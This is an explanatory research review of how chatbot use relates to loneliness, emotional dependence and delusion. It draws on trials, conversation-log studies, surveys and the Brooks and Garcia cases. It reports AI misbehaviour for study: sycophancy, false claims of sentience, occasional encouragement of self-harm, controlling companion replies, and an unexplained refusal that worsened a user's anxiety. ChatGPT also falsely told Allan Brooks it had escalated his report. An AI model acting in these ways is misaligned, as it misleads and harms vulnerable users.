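About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3 percent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can apparently reduce people's contact with others even if they don't become attached to it. This loss of contact would be hard to classify as emotional dependence, and a company that looked only for romance or confessions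 in its chats would miss it.

The result needs confirmation. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, but the effect they found was a third of that size, and the statistical evidence for it was only moderate (p = 0.028). More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group (26 percent versus 14 percent). If the less lonely members of the one-day group left, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the missing answers. Participants also knew what they had given up, and many people would expect a break from technology to do them good.

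### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People and length | What chance decided | Main effects | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or voice; type of conversation | None detected | Loneliness, socializing, dependence, problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Replika or word games | Stronger wish for company in the first two weeks | Loneliness, social health |
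| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warmth, topic, memory | More attachment to warm models | Emotional or social health, from warmth |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800, one conversation | Sycophantic or not | Surer of being right, less willing to make up | Later effects not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Less satisfying social life | Time with others |
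| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less loneliness, more contact in person | Emotional state, general well-being |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers compared chatbots with different things. A companion chatbot can help a lonely person more than YouTube does and still help less than another person would. Fang's trial gave every participant a chatbot, so it can show whether one kind differs from another, but it can't show whether chatbots help or harm.

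Timing also explains some of the difference between the short and longer experiments. The clearest benefits appear soon after a conversation, when people have just felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found the same immediate lift in mood, but the participants' health was unchanged a month later. So conversations may bring relief that has little lasting benefit.

The participants also differ. Guingrich and Graziano gave Replika to people who had not necessarily wanted a companion, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied established users. In Zhao's trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but how long they usually spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference. This is surprising if the effect depends on hours of use. It would make sense if people slowly lose the habit of asking each other for things, although long-standing account holders may differ from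 newer ones in other ways.

It is harder to explain why people in Ibrahim's trial felt slightly better understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, while in Kirk's trial that feeling faded. The trials used different models, and half of Kirk's participants were debating policy. Kirk's measure also combined feeling understood with feeling connected. The simplest way to find out would be to run both designs with the same model and questions, which nobody has done.

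### Isolated people, long use and rare harm

Most of the trials recruited ordinary adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Such samples include some lonely people but probably few who go days without speaking to another person. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy did not affect people with weaker social networks more than others. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not hold for people with no social network at all.

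Zhao's trial accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This requirement excluded some of the most dependent users, whom a study of dependence most needs to include.

The study of the wellness companion lasted six weeks, and the other trials about a month or less. In most of them, people chatted for minutes a day, at times the researchers set. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. But participants were not randomly assigned to keep using the app, and only 37 percent of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. The paper corrects for this statistically, but users who had become completely absorbed in a companion, or had a breakdown, might still be among those who never replied.

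Severe outcomes are too rare for trials of this size to measure reliably. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened attachment. At that rate, Fang's trial would have included one or two such people and Kirk's about three. Even if a trial of 2,000 people produced no cases of a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, which would be many people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Kirk's participants had a button for reporting harm during every conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. This is some evidence about supervised use for ten minutes a day, but very little about users who grieve for months when a company changes or closes their companion.

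Researchers can't ethically assign isolated people to a chatbot they expect to be harmful. They could instead work with a companion app to recruit its heavy users and randomly assign some of them a version that doesn't urge them to stay when they say goodbye. After a year, they would need to ask participants whether they had tried to cut down and failed and whether they still saw their friends, as well as whether they felt sad when parting from the chatbot.

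## What conversation records show

Records of real conversations can cover far more people than a trial, some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic have analyzed chats on their own services, users of companion apps have donated their chats to university researchers, and people who say a chatbot reinforced their delusions have shared their logs.

Conversation records show signs of emotional dependence in as few as 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users and as many as 63.2 percent of a set of companion-app conversations. The figures differ mainly because researchers counted different things in different groups of people.

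### How common dependence seems to be

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of people at about 1.2 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, but gave no new estimate of attachment. At the October rate, about 1.35 million people would have shown these possible signs.

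If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, the two percentages imply that about a fifth of their messages showed signs of attachment (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they sent more, which seems likely, the share was smaller. Most of their messages are therefore probably ordinary, such as a question about dinner or a work email.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so adding the percentages would count them twice.

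Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance far more often in 114 conversations from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika. Their classification, the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, lists 14 behaviors related to overreliance, drawn from 44 papers, and 35 harms, drawn from 69. They group the harms by whether they affect the user, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. Three to five people labeled each conversation, and a label counted only if most of them agreed on it.

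At least one of the behaviors appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2 percent), but in only 9.8 percent of the users' messages. Harms connected to the chatbot appeared in 12 conversations (10.5 percent).

The 63.2 percent is mostly mild behavior. The most common was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which occurred in 58 conversations. One user asked a chatbot to talk about its "life as a spy". Behaviors closer to the definition of overreliance were much rarer. In 16 conversations, users sought comfort from the chatbot in a way that the researchers labeled emotional dependence, and in five, users claimed that only the chatbot could meet their needs. The researchers applied the label for compulsively returning to the chatbot to one message.

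The harms also vary a lot in seriousness. More than half of the 117 instances were anger, distress or sadness, while the most serious harm listed, a divorce, appears once. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking for his name. His anger counts as a harm, but it came from a bad reply and doesn't show that he depended on the app. Another of the 12 cases centers on a fictional breakup with a chatbot, even though the researchers had excluded conversations that consisted only of role-play.

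### Why 0.15 percent and 63.2 percent can both be right

| | OpenAI's 0.15 percent | Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, for any purpose | Companion-app users who agreed to donate their chats |
| Unit | One user in one week | One conversation history of any length |
| Definition | Possible heightened attachment, such as exclusive attachment that damages relationships, well-being or obligations | Any of 14 behaviors, including sharing one's private life |
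| Threshold | Not public | One message |
| Who applied the labels | Mainly software | People |

The most obvious difference is in who was included. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a week to fix a spreadsheet counts as a user in OpenAI's figure, which lowers the percentage. Nguyen's group includes almost nobody like that, because people generally use Replika and Character.AI to talk to a character.

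Percentages depend on whether conversations or messages are counted, even when the people are the same. Nguyen's figures of 63.2 percent of conversations and 9.8 percent of messages describe the same chats. One qualifying message is enough to include a whole conversation, so a long conversation has more chances to qualify than a short one.

Nguyen and colleagues' figure would also have been smaller, 4.4 percent of conversations instead of 63.2, if they had counted only claims that the chatbot alone could meet the user's needs. The 4.4 percent is still about 30 times OpenAI's figure, but a companion app probably has more attached users than a general-purpose chatbot.

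The periods also differ. OpenAI's estimate covers a single week. If different people become attached at different times of the year, the share who do so at some point in the year is higher than in any one week. Nguyen's conversations cover no fixed period. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the average chat history covered 92 days, but half covered about two and a half hours or less. The 63.2 percent figure therefore only partly measures long-term use.

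Neither figure gives the share of companion-app users who are overreliant. People who donate their chats may be unusually open about their feelings or unembarrassed by what they wrote, and those most ashamed of their attachment probably didn't donate theirs.

### Why most flags for a rare pattern can be wrong

In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI described a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. To find a useful share of the real cases, the company has to accept some false alarms. It compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

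Suppose that 0.15 percent of users are attached in OpenAI's sense. A hypothetical detector flags 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 percent of other users unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results for a million users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not attached | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

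Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12 percent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just one in about a hundred unattached users, but there are so many unattached users that the false flags far outnumber the real cases.

False alarms affect prevalence estimates first. A company that counted every flag would report that 1.13 percent of users were attached, more than seven times the true figure. It could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would need to know their rate precisely. If the rate was 1 percent and the company assumed 0.9 percent, its corrected estimate would be 0.26 percent. If it assumed 1.1 percent, the estimate would be 0.04 percent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. It doesn't give its detector's precision or recall, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin of error around 0.15 percent should be.

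Detectors can also look more accurate in tests than they would be in use. Nguyen and colleagues used three open-source language models to look for the 14 behaviors, and judged that at least one setup worked satisfactorily for 12 of them. Their test sets contained one real example for every four others, to allow a fair comparison between common and rare behaviors. With that mix, 96 percent of the invented detector's flags would be correct. In the actual chats, 16 of 12,726 messages, or about 0.13 percent, contained a user's claim that only the chatbot could meet their needs. At that rate, about 10 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues caution against reading their results as precision in real use.

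None of the models found the other two behaviors, which were users saying they no longer need to talk to others and users compulsively returning to the chatbot. These behaviors are close to the core meaning of "exclusive" and "compulsive" in the definition of overreliance. But the chats contained only five examples of one and one of the other, so the models may have failed more because examples were scarce than because the task was difficult.

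Checking flagged users a second time would remove most of the false flags if the second check made different mistakes. A second detector that was equally accurate, and whose errors were independent of the first's, would confirm 1,215 of the 1,350 real cases and only about 100 of the 9,985 false ones, so 92 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But the same sarcasm or role-play will often mislead two language models reading the same chat. A human reviewer would probably make different mistakes, though a stranger would then be reading what the user said in confidence.

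The precision a company needs depends on how it responds to a flag. A false flag does little harm if it only leads ChatGPT to ask a user what she thinks before giving its own opinion. Alerting a relative could do more harm if 88 percent of the flags are false. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, because a false alarm can disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive.

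### A small group accounts for most emotional use

In an earlier OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional content. Five looked for broad themes, such as loneliness or possible dependence, and the other 20 looked for specific signs, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the data as nearly 40 million interactions, but this probably refers to the roughly 36 million labels.

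Phang and colleagues focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through Advanced Voice Mode. They compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often.

Emotional use varied widely among power users. In a group of about 6,000 who mostly wrote and spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers for emotional use in less than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on companion apps, where five conversations contained 61 percent of the messages with a behavior related to overreliance.

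An average across all users can hide a serious problem. If a company makes its chatbot slightly colder, average emotional use may barely change, while the few people who rely on it most may be very upset. The company would have to report results for the heaviest users separately to see this.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed about the same or fell, which counts against the idea that heavy use normally deepens attachment. For a small group, the share rose steadily, and a company looking for dependence would want to catch that rise early.

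The study could easily have missed someone like Nora. It selected power users by their voice messages, so a person who typed to ChatGPT for four hours every night would not have qualified as one. The researchers assumed, plausibly, that the heaviest users would also be the most emotional, but this leaves out people who have short, intense conversations. Long conversations produced more false alarms because one matching message was enough to label the whole conversation. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

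About 400 people answered a survey and had enough conversations in English to compare. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real but doesn't show that the friendship harmed these users.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

Anthropic's researchers looked for a different problem, in which Claude takes over some of the user's thinking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways a conversation could leave people less in control of their own lives.

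Reality distortion means that the user comes to believe something false. Value judgment distortion means that the user adopts a moral judgment that doesn't fit their values, and action distortion means that the user acts against those values. For example, if Claude assures a woman without good evidence that her partner is lying to her, it may distort her view of reality. If it tells her that protecting herself matters more than talking things through, it may replace her values with its own. If it writes the breakup message and she sends it unchanged, she may have done something she otherwise wouldn't have.

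Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each distortion, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, "severe" includes cases where the chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information. For the other two, it means the user systematically hands over moral judgments, or many decisions in different parts of life.

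| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Typical behavior by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | About 1 in 1,300 | Confirming a suspicion or theory without good evidence |
| Value judgment | About 1 in 2,100 | Declaring someone "toxic" or telling the user what to prioritize |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | Writing complete messages or plans for personal decisions |

Mild potential for distortion was far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, according to Anthropic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Because coding makes up such a large part of Claude's use, an overall rate is a poor measure of the risk for people who come for personal advice.

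Reality distortion overlaps only slightly with capability misunderstanding, because it covers beliefs about any subject. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Claude contributed to reality distortion more often by agreeing with users than by making things up. In Nora's case, the assistant's claim that Elise was manipulative would be a clear example of a value judgment and might well count as reality distortion too.

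The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which may make distortions more likely but are not distortions themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe reliance or dependency in 1 in 2,500. Authority projection, where the user treats Claude as a master or a divine authority, was severe in 1 in 3,900. The more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation had potential for distortion.

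The figures for attachment and reliance come closest in this study to measuring emotional dependence, but they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15 percent because Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts users. A man who tells Claude he loves it in 30 conversations a week counts 30 times in Anthropic's figures, but only once if he says it in just one of them. OpenAI's method would count him once in either case.

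The researchers found signs in some conversations that a distortion had already happened. About 0.048 percent contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Another 0.018 percent showed the user acting against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

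The rates of severe cases depend on how well Claude Opus 4.5, which made the ratings, can tell "severe" from "moderate". Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every severe case moderate would pass it. An earlier screening step also missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations. In one obvious error, the category for users who submit to Claude as an authority also included users who ordered Claude to call them "Master".

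### Users like many of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values. These conversations, which showed signs of actual action or value judgment distortion, scored below average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still scored above average, which makes sense because people who still believe it have no reason to complain.

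These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked Claude's help with a letter and ignored its comments about her sister. But the result fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering replies, and here the users chose the topics themselves.

Training models only to earn thumbs up could make these distortions more common. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested Anthropic's preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training in place of a human rater. They gave it 360 invented conversations in which a reply could easily take over the user's judgment. Users seem to like replies that do this, but choosing the replies the model scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common.

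### Conversations that became delusional

The most serious cases come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, in which Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 people. Many participants came from a support group for people who had suffered emotional harm from AI, and one had died by suicide. All the logs came from cases of reported psychological harm, and the researchers left out any without signs of delusion, so the sample can show what happens in such cases but not how common they are.

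Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. More than 45 percent of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed either delusional thinking or related signs, such as treating the chatbot as a person. In 21.2 percent of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. More than 70 percent of chatbot messages contained some form of sycophancy, and in over a third of their messages the chatbots told users that their ideas had grand significance.

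The chatbots' replies to people in danger were inconsistent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 percent. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 17 percent and one-third. Even the lower rate is alarming, although it comes from only 82 messages.

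Conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. The analysis controlled for how far into the conversation the message came, but not for how the user felt that day.

These logs don't reliably show capability misunderstanding. One of the 28 labels covers a chatbot that falsely implies it has access to something or can take an action, but the language model that applied the labels barely agreed with human raters on it. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 for this label, compared with 0.57 across all labels. The humans agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.45. To judge whether "I'll let someone know" is false, a rater has to know what the product could do that day, and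 the chat often doesn't contain that information.

Newer models respond better to the same conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had more recent models write the chatbot's next reply to each of 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs. In the excerpts chosen to test for delusional content, such as endorsement of a delusion, 86.2 percent of the original replies contained it, compared with 15.6 percent of GPT-5.4's.

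This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and when it answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3 percent. The drop from 50.3 to 15.6 percent is a fairer measure and still large. Progress was not steady, though, as GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 32.3 percent.

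The replays are also direct evidence that conversation length matters. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Part of such an effect could come from a new model imitating the original chatbot's earlier replies. After adjusting for those replies, the researchers still found that every 100 extra messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of closeness to the user by about 6. Sycophancy did not clearly change, which fits the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that length alone doesn't make models more agreeable.

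A replay can't show how users would have responded to better answers, because each new message in the log is a reaction to what the old chatbot said. If users had talked to GPT-5.4 from the first day, some of these conversations might never have become delusional, while others might still have done so, but more slowly.

### What the records leave out

A chat log records only the parts of a user's life that the user mentions. If a user never says that she has stopped calling her friends, her log may look the same as the log of someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and sees friends on weekends. OpenAI's estimate therefore probably misses people who don't mention that they have lost touch with friends. It may also include people who complain to ChatGPT about their friends but see them often.

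Regret is also hard to find in conversation records, because someone who sends a message written by Claude and loses a friend over it may never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low. That would be true if the classifiers made no false alarms, but because actual distortion is so rare, false alarms could make the rates too high.

Anthropic's researchers also looked at each conversation separately. If one person received mild reassurance from a chatbot on 60 evenings, their data would contain 60 mild conversations with nothing to link them. OpenAI and Nguyen's team could follow individuals, but only within a single service. A user who gets upset with Replika and moves to ChatGPT would appear to have recovered.

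Records alone also can't establish cause and effect. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether a user's conversations had become more emotional because of ChatGPT or because of something like a divorce. In Anthropic's data, potential for distortion in rated conversations increased over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise was gradual, and users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about basic mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations.

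Outsiders can check only some of this work. OpenAI published the instructions for its 2025 classifiers, and Anthropic published those for its ratings, so another company could apply them to its own chats. But nobody outside the two companies can rerun them on the original conversations. OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations it examined for its estimate of 0.15 percent, or give a margin of error. Some of the university research has ties to OpenAI as well. One member of Nguyen's team sits on the company's council on well-being, and Moore's team received a gift and free use of models from it.

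Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which no harm followed. These would be especially useful because researchers could compare people who became dependent with people who behaved similarly and did not. But the records would be hard to anonymize. Moore's team needed both software and eight people to remove identifying details from short excerpts, and found this infeasible for longer ones. The chats also describe partners, relatives and friends who never agreed to take part in research. Nora could donate her two months of conversations, for example, but much of their content is about Elise.

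## What users, surveys and individual cases report

Users can report things missing from a chat log, such as a friendship that ended. But they can be wrong about the cause, and those who come forward are rarely typical users.

### Taxonomies drawn from users' accounts

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) began sorting conversations with Replika using categories from existing lists of AI harms. Those categories focused on outcomes such as financial loss and did not cover a chatbot that manipulates, harasses or "cheats on" its user. The team therefore drew on research about how people mistreat each other in relationships, and identified 13 harmful behaviors in six groups.

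The team studied 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 people posted, mostly as screenshots, to Reddit's largest Replika forum between 2017 and March 2023. The table gives each group's share of the excerpts the team judged harmful.

| Group | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user says stop |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user mentions that their daughter was bullied |
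| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Claiming not to feel like an AI anymore |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has been watching people |

The main addition to the expert lists is "relational transgression", which means breaking the rules people expect a partner or friend to keep. It includes attempts at control, such as Replika telling a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. The category describes chatbot behavior that could encourage dependence, which most expert lists treat as something that happens to the user.

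Misunderstandings about what a chatbot can do are harder to find in the scheme, because the group for false information combines false claims about the chatbot's own abilities with ordinary errors, such as calling the French Open a golf tournament. Some of the privacy cases may also be misunderstandings. Users felt spied on when Replika seemed to know about their clothes or routines, but a lucky guess could produce the same feeling.

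Zhang and colleagues also assign the AI one of four roles, depending on who starts the harmful behavior and how directly the AI takes part. A perpetrator starts the behavior and carries it out, for example by insulting the user. An instigator starts it and encourages the user to join in. If the user starts it, the AI is a facilitator when it actively helps and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. In Nora's case, the assistant was an enabler if she had already been disparaging Elise, but an instigator if it first suggested that Elise was manipulative. Training a model not to volunteer such judgments would address only the instigation.

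Harmful behavior appeared in 29.3 percent of the excerpts, but this doesn't measure how often Replika conversations go wrong, because people post screenshots of moments that stand out. Some users also provoked those moments. In one popular challenge, they handed Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. The labeling may also have raised the figure. Human coders found harm in 454 of a random sample of 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7 percent. GPT-4o labeled the rest alone, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, so the model probably labeled excerpts as harmful more readily than people did.

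*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025), by a group based largely at Microsoft, surveyed 283 people. Screening, rather than the use of a forum, skewed this sample. The researchers recruited 96 percent of participants through a product-testing website, where people qualified only if they had experience of mental health problems and had already suffered a negative psychological effect from a chatbot. About half of the incidents participants described had interfered with daily life. That figure is a share of bad experiences, so it doesn't measure how often users have them.

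The resulting taxonomy separates 19 chatbot behaviors from 21 psychological impacts, and adds 15 kinds of context, such as loneliness or a history of trauma. The expert lists mostly lack this context. Chandra and colleagues illustrate its role with two composite characters who both receive a harmful suggestion. John, who is restless but coping, loses some trust in the AI. Advice to "regain discipline" physically harms Leah, who is struggling with her body image.

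One survey participant asked a chatbot for ways to reduce anxiety, and its refusal, which it didn't properly explain, made the anxiety worse. A company could easily mistake such a refusal for a safety success. But in the researchers' workshops with seven mental health advocates, one wanted chatbots to refuse all medical questions. Others wanted a middle course, in which the chatbot responds with sympathy, explains what it can't do and suggests somewhere else to turn.

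One participant reported that their family had come to see them as "weak-willed or too emotional" after the chatbot incident. Nobody had leaked anything, so a company that looked only for privacy breaches would miss this loss of standing.

The third taxonomy comes from posts on two Reddit forums devoted to the dangers of AI and to chatbot addiction. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) sorts 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 into 14 themes, with help from language models, and groups the themes into five dimensions: difficulty regulating one's own use, loss of control, attempts to make sense of AI, socially amplified fears, and technical risk and recovery.

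Its most useful addition is an account of what happens after people recognize a problem. One theme covers relapse, recovery and support, another covers coping strategies, and together they account for 19 percent of the posts in the team's breakdown. Some users describe deleting an app and rebuilding their days around exercise and other people. A list of harms alone would give a company no reason to ask whether users who try to cut down succeed.

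Difficulty regulating use was the largest dimension, at 38.6 percent, but that figure depends largely on which forums were sampled and how many posts came from each. A forum about chatbot addiction attracts posts about addiction, while many posts in the other forum are about human extinction, deepfakes or lost jobs, which have little to do with anyone's own chats. The breakdown also adds up to only 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected.

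This kind of recruiting is a reasonable way to find out which harms exist. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects for the same reason, and they don't treat the number of reports as the number of patients affected.

### How many people turn to chatbots for comfort

Surveys of the general population avoid the forums' bias, but their results depend heavily on wording. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked American adults, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 people, about half of whom used chatbots. The table also includes a *Washington Post* poll cited in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) in the Harvard Gazette.

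| Use | Share of chatbot users | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| "For companionship" (Pew) | 8% | 4% |
| "For emotional support or advice" (Pew) | 20% | 10% |
| Personal matters, such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection (*Washington Post*) | Not reported | 27% |

The broadest wording gives a figure almost seven times as high as the narrowest does. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to his brother might say yes to the last question and no to the first. The word "ever" also groups a person who sought comfort once after a bad day with someone who does so every night.

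These results measure emotional reliance, not how many people are harmed. The share of chatbot users who have ever sought emotional support is more than 100 times the 0.15 percent that OpenAI reports for heightened attachment. The two figures cover different products and periods, but the gap is so large that most people who seek support from a chatbot probably never show signs of heightened attachment.

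Young adults are the most likely to get emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts their share at twice that of adults overall. In a June 2026 survey for Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 49 percent of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23 percent said they do more to help. Among all adults, 39 percent said chatbots do more to hurt, 19 percent said they do more to help, and 27 percent weren't sure.

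People are much less pessimistic about their own use. In the February survey, 72 percent of chatbot users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 15 percent saw some harm and 13 percent some benefit. More thought chatbots made them happier (16 percent) than less happy (9 percent). The questions explain part of the contrast, since most chatbot users aren't using them for loneliness. People may also base their view of lonely users on news stories, but they can misjudge their own lives too. Few participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues would have had reason to suspect beforehand that ChatGPT was keeping them from their relatives.

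*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report on a national survey by Elon University, found that 39 percent of users felt they were becoming overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. A company that classified this result as emotional dependence would wrongly include, for example, students who worry about relying on chatbots for their essays. The survey also found that 22 percent of users have felt manipulated, which is more relevant but doesn't show what the chatbot did.

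This polling barely covers capability misunderstanding. Pew asked users how confident they were in their ability to use chatbots, and 37 percent said they were extremely or very confident, as Nora probably would have. Pew didn't ask what they thought a chatbot remembers or whom it can alert.

### Allan Brooks and the report that nobody received

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a Canadian named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted nearly a month and produced over a million words of transcripts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read them with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened when Brooks realized he had been deluded.

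Brooks told ChatGPT that someone had to report this to OpenAI immediately. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". Brooks asked whether that was true. ChatGPT assured him that it had manually triggered an internal alert, in addition to one that his distress had set off automatically. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT answered that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

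ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether the company's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Those systems might have flagged this one, since OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

Brooks's case involved two harms that are easy to confuse. His belief in his discoveries was a delusion of the kind that Moore and colleagues found in their chat logs. His uncertainty about the report was an ordinary product problem, and it continued after the delusion ended. By then he was thinking clearly enough to doubt ChatGPT's answers, but the only way to check them within the chat was to ask ChatGPT again, and that produced a more detailed falsehood. A company that treated the whole episode as a mental health case might train its model to stop endorsing grand theories but not to stop making false promises.

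To prevent such promises, Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Other users would benefit too. Another distressed man, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team about "a deeply troubling experience". The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the information it stored about him. When he protested, he received general advice about hallucinations. A third attempt went no better. He sued OpenAI that November.

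### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI and had formed a romantic relationship with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. Google had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders.

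Garcia alleged that the company released a product it knew could be dangerous to children, that its characters had sexual conversations with her son, and that he became withdrawn as he used it more. She also alleged that the characters passed themselves off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that he was too young to understand that the character he loved wasn't real. But the *New York Times* reported that he knew he was talking to a program. If so, a clearer notice probably wouldn't have kept him from becoming attached.

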